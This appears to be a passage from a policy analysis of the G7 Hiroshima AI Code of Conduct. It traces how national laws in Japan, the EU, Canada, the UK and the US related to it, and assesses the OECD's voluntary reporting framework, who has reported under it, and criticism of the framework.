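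Within a year the government had changed direction. Habuka's February 2025 CSIS report analyzes the interim report of the AI Policy Study Group, an expert committee under the Cabinet Office. The committee preferred to rely on existing laws for each sector and on companies' voluntary efforts. It also proposed a central body to collect information about serious incidents, without legal sanctions. Habuka attributes the change to the complexity of AI risks, the difficulty of assessing advanced models, President Trump's deregulation, and an October 2024 election in which the ruling party lost its majority.

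He found the lighter approach reasonable because he thought AI mostly amplifies existing risks and creates few new ones. If a bank's AI system treats borrowers unfairly, for example, a financial regulator is well placed to deal with it. The argument is less convincing for the most advanced models because they don't belong to any one sector. The Code's own list of risks also includes models that copy themselves, which no existing regulator is responsible for.

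Habuka proposed that the new body continually publish guidance on interpreting laws, testing safety and writing contracts, and that it replace the study group's closed discussions with an open process. He also warned against using information the body collected to criticize the companies that supplied it, because companies that refused to cooperate would then escape scrutiny.

Parliament approved the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. Habuka had said in March that he expected a decision by the end of the year. He was right about the contents. The Act has no penalties, and the Future of Privacy Forum describes companies' only direct obligation as a duty to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures. Japanese media have reported that the government could probably name companies responsible for serious infringements of people's rights, which might be a considerable deterrent in Japan.

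The Act leaves room for the Code because it directs the government to create guidelines in line with international standards, but this instruction is general and does not refer to the Code. The Act is also a much weaker basis for using the Code than the Basic Law, because it has no mandatory measures that the Code could explain.

### The EU wrote its own code

Habuka and Socol de la Osa made their most specific suggestion for the EU. The AI Act calls for codes of practice that take international approaches into account, and they saw this as a chance for the EU to refer to the Hiroshima Code or incorporate its contents.

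The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, after nearly a year of drafting. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), the code is not legally binding but helps companies show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign it must still meet the Act's requirements and show how they do so in some other way.

This is very close to what Habuka had in mind, a voluntary text that gains force from the law behind it. That force has grown since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026).

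However, the text with this privileged position is the EU's own, and the EU has not given the Hiroshima Code the same status under the Act. It is unclear whether the EU's drafters drew on it, and shared subjects such as transparency and safety wouldn't show that they did. A developer that follows both codes has to work to two documents, although much of the underlying work may be the same.

### No new law in Canada or the United Kingdom

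In Canada, the authors hoped that AIDA would turn the Code's principles into enforceable rules. The bill lapsed when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025, a month before the journal article appeared. In June 2026, New Space Economy's *How Does AI Governance Work in 2026* (2026) still described Canadian legislation as planned. Canada's voluntary code is older than the Hiroshima Code, so it can't count as adoption either.

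The paper made a looser suggestion for the United Kingdom, which was that the government could draw on the Code as it developed rules for powerful general-purpose systems and updated its Emerging Processes document. The government had promised that update by the end of 2024. The Conservative government that made these plans lost power in July 2024, before the journal version was submitted. The new Labour government said it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

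The lack of new law disappointed some of the Hiroshima AI Process's supporters. In June 2025, CAIDP urged G7 leaders to turn the principles into enforceable legal protections, arguing that voluntary commitments would not provide enough legal clarity.

### American rules came from the states

Habuka and Socol de la Osa thought the Code could become "a crucial reference" for American policy. They pointed to Biden's executive order and to more than 105 draft bills on AI, over 35 of them about reducing risk. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. Binding rules for developers of advanced AI came instead from the states, which their discussion of the United States had not covered.

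California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they incorporate international standards, but it doesn't name the Hiroshima Code. It is unclear whether the New York law does.

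Laws that match the same action in the annex can still have different requirements, even within one country. The California and New York laws would both fill the cell for action 4, on sharing information about incidents, but California allows 15 days for a report and New York allows 72 hours. A company could therefore meet California's deadline and miss New York's.

At the federal level, the Trump administration returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Outside audits resemble the independent testing in action 1, but they also resemble the external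 red-teaming that American companies promised the White House in July 2023, three months before the Code existed. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the accord drew on the G7 text.

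## Where he found the Code too vague, and what company reports show

Although the Code overlaps with national rules, Habuka and Socol de la Osa concluded that it "lacks the material specificity" to guide companies effectively, and they asked the G7 to develop a more detailed version. Habuka (2025) also reviewed the process in a solo article for the *Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan*, *Challenges and Prospects of International Rule-Making for Frontier AI*.

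CAIDP's list of the process's official documents, which runs to December 2025, includes no revised Code. Instead, the OECD publishes companies' own accounts of how they apply the 2023 text. These reports help test Habuka's criticism that the Code is too vague, because companies with clear guidance should give answers that readers can compare.

### Proposals for a second version

Habuka and his co-author first asked for a glossary, pointing out that nobody had settled which systems count as "advanced". The test could be the amount of computation used in training, the size and quality of the training data, or the kinds of input and output a model handles. They don't choose between these. A computing threshold would probably be the easiest to check, but the G7 would have to keep updating it as developers learned to build stronger models with less computation.

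They proposed a list of typical risks, including deepfakes, copyright infringement, job losses and environmental damage, and a method for sorting AI systems by how much harm they could do. The AI Act's categories were one possible model for sorting them. For day-to-day procedures, the Code could draw on existing standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organization manages its AI.

They also wanted a standard form for the transparency reports under action 3, perhaps based on the standard record that British public bodies use to describe their algorithms. A second form would cover incidents, so that developers could learn from failures at other companies. These look like the most practical proposals, since governments can agree on what a form should contain without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

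The remaining proposals would take the Code further from its 2023 text:

- **Human rights:** firmer guidance, with references to existing international agreements, safeguards for free expression and explanations for people affected by AI decisions.
- **Government use:** limits on public bodies, including a legal basis, a legitimate aim and independent oversight.
- **Certification and audits:** checks on high-risk advanced systems before and after release, with repeated audits.
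- **Redress:** quick, cheap ways to settle disputes, and discussion of whether to shift the burden of proof, so that a developer might have to show that its system did not cause the harm.
- **Deployers and users:** an extension of the Code beyond developers, with a clearer division of responsibility.

Better drafting would not be enough to make some of these changes. A voluntary code can't change the burden of proof in court, for example, so each country would have to legislate. The drafters also kept the Code abstract so that governments could agree on it, and Habuka and Socol de la Osa do not explain how the G7 would agree on a much more demanding one.

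### How the reporting framework works

In March 2024, G7 ministers asked the OECD for ways to monitor the Code. CSIS published the first version of the study two months later, so the OECD's framework can't have been a response to the study's proposals. The OECD tested a draft that summer with 20 organizations from 10 countries, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process*, and opened the framework on 7 February 2025.

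Reporting involves five steps:

1. An organization checks that it is eligible. It must be based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI or another jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's AI principles.
2. It answers a questionnaire. The original version had 39 mostly open questions in seven sections, covering risk identification, risk management and security, transparency, governance and incidents, labeling of AI content, safety research, and benefits to society.
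3. It attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. The OECD checks that the organization is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work.
5. The OECD publishes the report in full and lists the organization under the "HAIP brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process. The organization should report again within 12 months.

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* states that staff will not assess or verify the substance of companies' answers, and that a listing does not endorse a company's practices or certify that it complies with the Code. The OECD may delist an organization that knowingly gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. But the published rules describe no procedure for detecting such cases, so delisting probably depends on a journalist, researcher or employee exposing the problem.

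The framework's first question leaves each company to define a vague term in the Code for itself. In the *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) from ABEJA, a Japanese AI company, that question is how the organization defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks", a term the Code leaves undefined. Readers can learn from the answer what ABEJA means by the term, but other companies are free to define it differently.

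### Who has reported

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* names the first 19 organizations to report, in spring 2025:

- **United States:** Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce and a small research and education business, West Lake.
- **Japan:** Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank.
- **Elsewhere:** AI21 Labs (Israel), TELUS (Canada), Data Privacy and AI and KYP.ai (both Germany), MGOIT (Romania) and Fayston Preparatory School (South Korea).

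Six more, including Amazon and Hitachi, had joined by the end of the year. On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0, which has separate tracks for companies that develop models, build applications or deploy AI. It also replaced the free-text form with one that combines multiple-choice and written answers.

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published another 35 reports. Sixteen came from organizations that had also reported in 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and apparently Google. The other 19 came from new participants, among them the Canadian developer Cohere and the Paris transport operator RATP. Ten of the 35 came from French organizations, compared with none in 2025, probably because of France's G7 presidency.

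In total, 44 organizations have reported, including several of the most important American developers. That is a decent result for a voluntary scheme. But most of the newcomers use AI or build products on it, while the Code is for developers of the most advanced systems.

Several of those developers have not reported, including Meta and xAI, the creator of the Grok models. No Chinese company has reported either. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organizations, including France's Mistral AI, had pledged to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had done so by the end of November. No British or Italian organization appears on the list, although Italy held the G7 presidency when the framework was developed.

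The annual deadline also seems weak. Nine of the 25 organizations that reported in 2025 had gone more than a year without a new report, including SoftBank, Preferred Networks and Amazon, which was a month late.

### What the first reports contained

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analyzes the first 20 reports and presents its results as preliminary. Many organizations described red-teaming and using AI tools to evaluate their models. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. Larger technology companies generally had more advanced methods, especially for risks to society.

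Other practices were less developed. Most organizations told users when AI was involved, but few beyond some large companies used watermarks or similar technical tools, which action 7 of the Code encourages. Companies that sell to the public tended to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to businesses disclosed information mainly in contracts. The OECD also acknowledges in *G7 AI transparency reporting*, its summary of the findings, that the reports are sometimes hard to compare.

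Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, explain why. Their study for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two Washington research organizations, covers 24 reports, a survey with 110 responses, and interviews. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten combined company policies with information on particular models, and one focused on models. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change or remove.

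A hospital choosing between two AI suppliers might find that one describes a company-wide testing program, while the other links to test results for a single model. The hospital would learn that both do some testing, but not which product is safer. More detail would not always help, because most organizations did not clearly separate current practices from plans. They also rarely gave figures such as error rates. Bogen and colleagues attribute this partly to the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how.

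Their judgment that most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify" supports Habuka's criticism well. Their survey is weaker evidence than their reading of the reports, because they recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all submitted reports and donate to Brookings, and one author has since moved to Amazon Web Services. If these ties had any effect, they more likely softened the criticism.

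### Which proposals the framework has met

The table compares the proposals with the original questionnaire and the announced changes in version 2.0.

| Proposal | Met? | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | In part | A Japanese government guide to the framework includes a glossary |
| Test for "advanced" systems | No | The OECD's definition for participants would cover almost any AI system |
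| List of risks and risk categories | No | The original form left companies to define and classify risks |
| Standard transparency reports | In part | Companies answer common questions, but mostly about the whole organization |
| Standard incident reports | No | Companies describe how they handle incidents, with no common form for reporting one |
| Firmer human rights guidance | No | The Code's guidance is unchanged |
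| Limits on government use | No | The framework sets none |
| Certification and audits | No | The OECD explicitly rules out treating a listing as certification |
| Redress for harm | No | The framework creates no remedy |
| Duties for deployers and users | In part | Deployers have their own questions, but no new duties |

None of the ten is fully met. The test is partly unfair, because the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor the Code, not to write a new one. But monitoring was also the G7's main practical follow-up, and it left most of the gaps Habuka identified open.

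The standard format is the closest match, but the framework mostly gives an overview of the company, while action 3 calls for a report on each significant new release. A developer could complete the questionnaire every year and still publish very little about its latest model.

The glossary is a smaller step. The guide containing it also explains the purpose of each question and describes good practice from earlier reports, according to *『広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き』の概要*, a summary from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The guide should help Japanese companies fill in the form, but one country's guide can't settle what terms mean across the G7.

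The action plan that the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted in Tokyo in March 2026 does not fill the gaps either. The group's members and partner organizations will hold workshops on the framework, share information about AI governance and run training courses. Some projects are promising. Singapore's media regulator plans to compare the Code with guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and the European nonprofit SaferAI proposed a workshop on modeling large-scale risks from the most advanced AI. But participation is voluntary, and several companies' entries mainly describe things they already do. The plan contains no proposal to revise the Code.

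### Habuka's verdict and a use for the reports in Japan

In his October 2025 CSIS report, Habuka wrote that the Guiding Principles, the Code and the monitoring of its use could be seen as "a successful example" of Japan's approach to interoperability. This doesn't contradict his earlier criticism, because governments can succeed in agreeing on a common text and questionnaire even if both lack detail. But he made this assessment without returning to the changes that he and Socol de la Osa had called crucial.

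The reports support a modest version of Habuka's claim. Organizations in 11 countries with quite different laws have answered a common set of questions, and a multinational company can use its report to explain itself to customers in all of those countries. However, the OECD now warns that participation is not "compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks". A company that has reported to the OECD must therefore still satisfy the European Commission separately, which falls short of interoperability as he defined it in 2023.

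He also suggested that the Japanese government could use the reporting framework when it investigates advanced models under the AI Promotion Act, which allows it to look into AI risks and incidents. Officials could start with a developer's published answers and ask only about what was missing. This would save both sides work and give companies a stronger reason to answer carefully.

It would work only as a starting point, though. The answers are unverified, many don't concern a specific model, and some major developers haven't submitted any. Companies might also write less if they expected investigators to read their reports.

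### Criticism of voluntary reporting

da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025), in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*, identify the most serious weakness. An organization that completes the questionnaire can appear under the HAIP brand even if its facts are wrong or its safety practices are poor. They wanted G7 governments to make reporting mandatory, through legislation or as a condition of public contracts and funding. They also proposed a council of experts and other interested groups to review the reports and recommend improvements. CAIDP, which wants enforceable rules, nevertheless called the first reports a meaningful step toward public accountability.

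Supporters of the voluntary design reply that it spreads good practice and gets companies to take part. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, argued in an OECD (2025) press release that common reference points can reduce regulatory fragmentation and help smaller firms adopt AI. Microsoft's Amanda Craig said the framework could streamline reporting. Participants also strongly opposed any ranking of the reports, because it could punish companies that admitted problems and discourage others from joining.

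The objection to ranking is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the criticism about accuracy, because the OECD could check a sample of factual statements without scoring anyone. Bogen and colleagues suggest an even easier step: companies could state in each report which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. Readers would then know how much to trust each part, and the OECD would not have to judge the companies itself.

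Mandatory reporting would cover the developers that have not submitted reports, but it has little political support. When da Mota and colleagues proposed it in June 2025, Canada's AI minister had just said that the country would not pursue comprehensive regulation alone. That December, under Canada's presidency, G7 ministers merely noted the interest in "continued uptake" of the framework and asked the OECD to make the reports easier to understand. Making reporting a condition of public contracts is more realistic, since governments can do this without regulating the whole industry.

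### Have companies changed what they do?

The number of reports is evidence that companies are willing to describe their practices, but not that the Code changed those practices. Large developers often answered by linking to safety policies and model documentation they had already published. Anthropic, for instance, describes in its report how it applies its own Responsible Scaling Policy. According to the OECD, some companies took part to signal support for international norms, while others were preparing for regulation or reassuring clients.

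The best evidence of change concerns internal organization. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. This benefit is plausible, especially for companies that had never written down their procedures in one place. But the evidence comes from the participants themselves, and it doesn't show that any company tested a model more thoroughly, fixed a dangerous flaw or delayed a release.

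Researchers could now run a better test using the 16 organizations that reported in both years. They could compare each organization's two reports, look for new safeguards, and ask the organization whether the Code contributed to them. Version 2.0 makes the comparison harder because some questions have changed and companies now choose many of their answers from a list, so an apparent improvement could reflect the new form.
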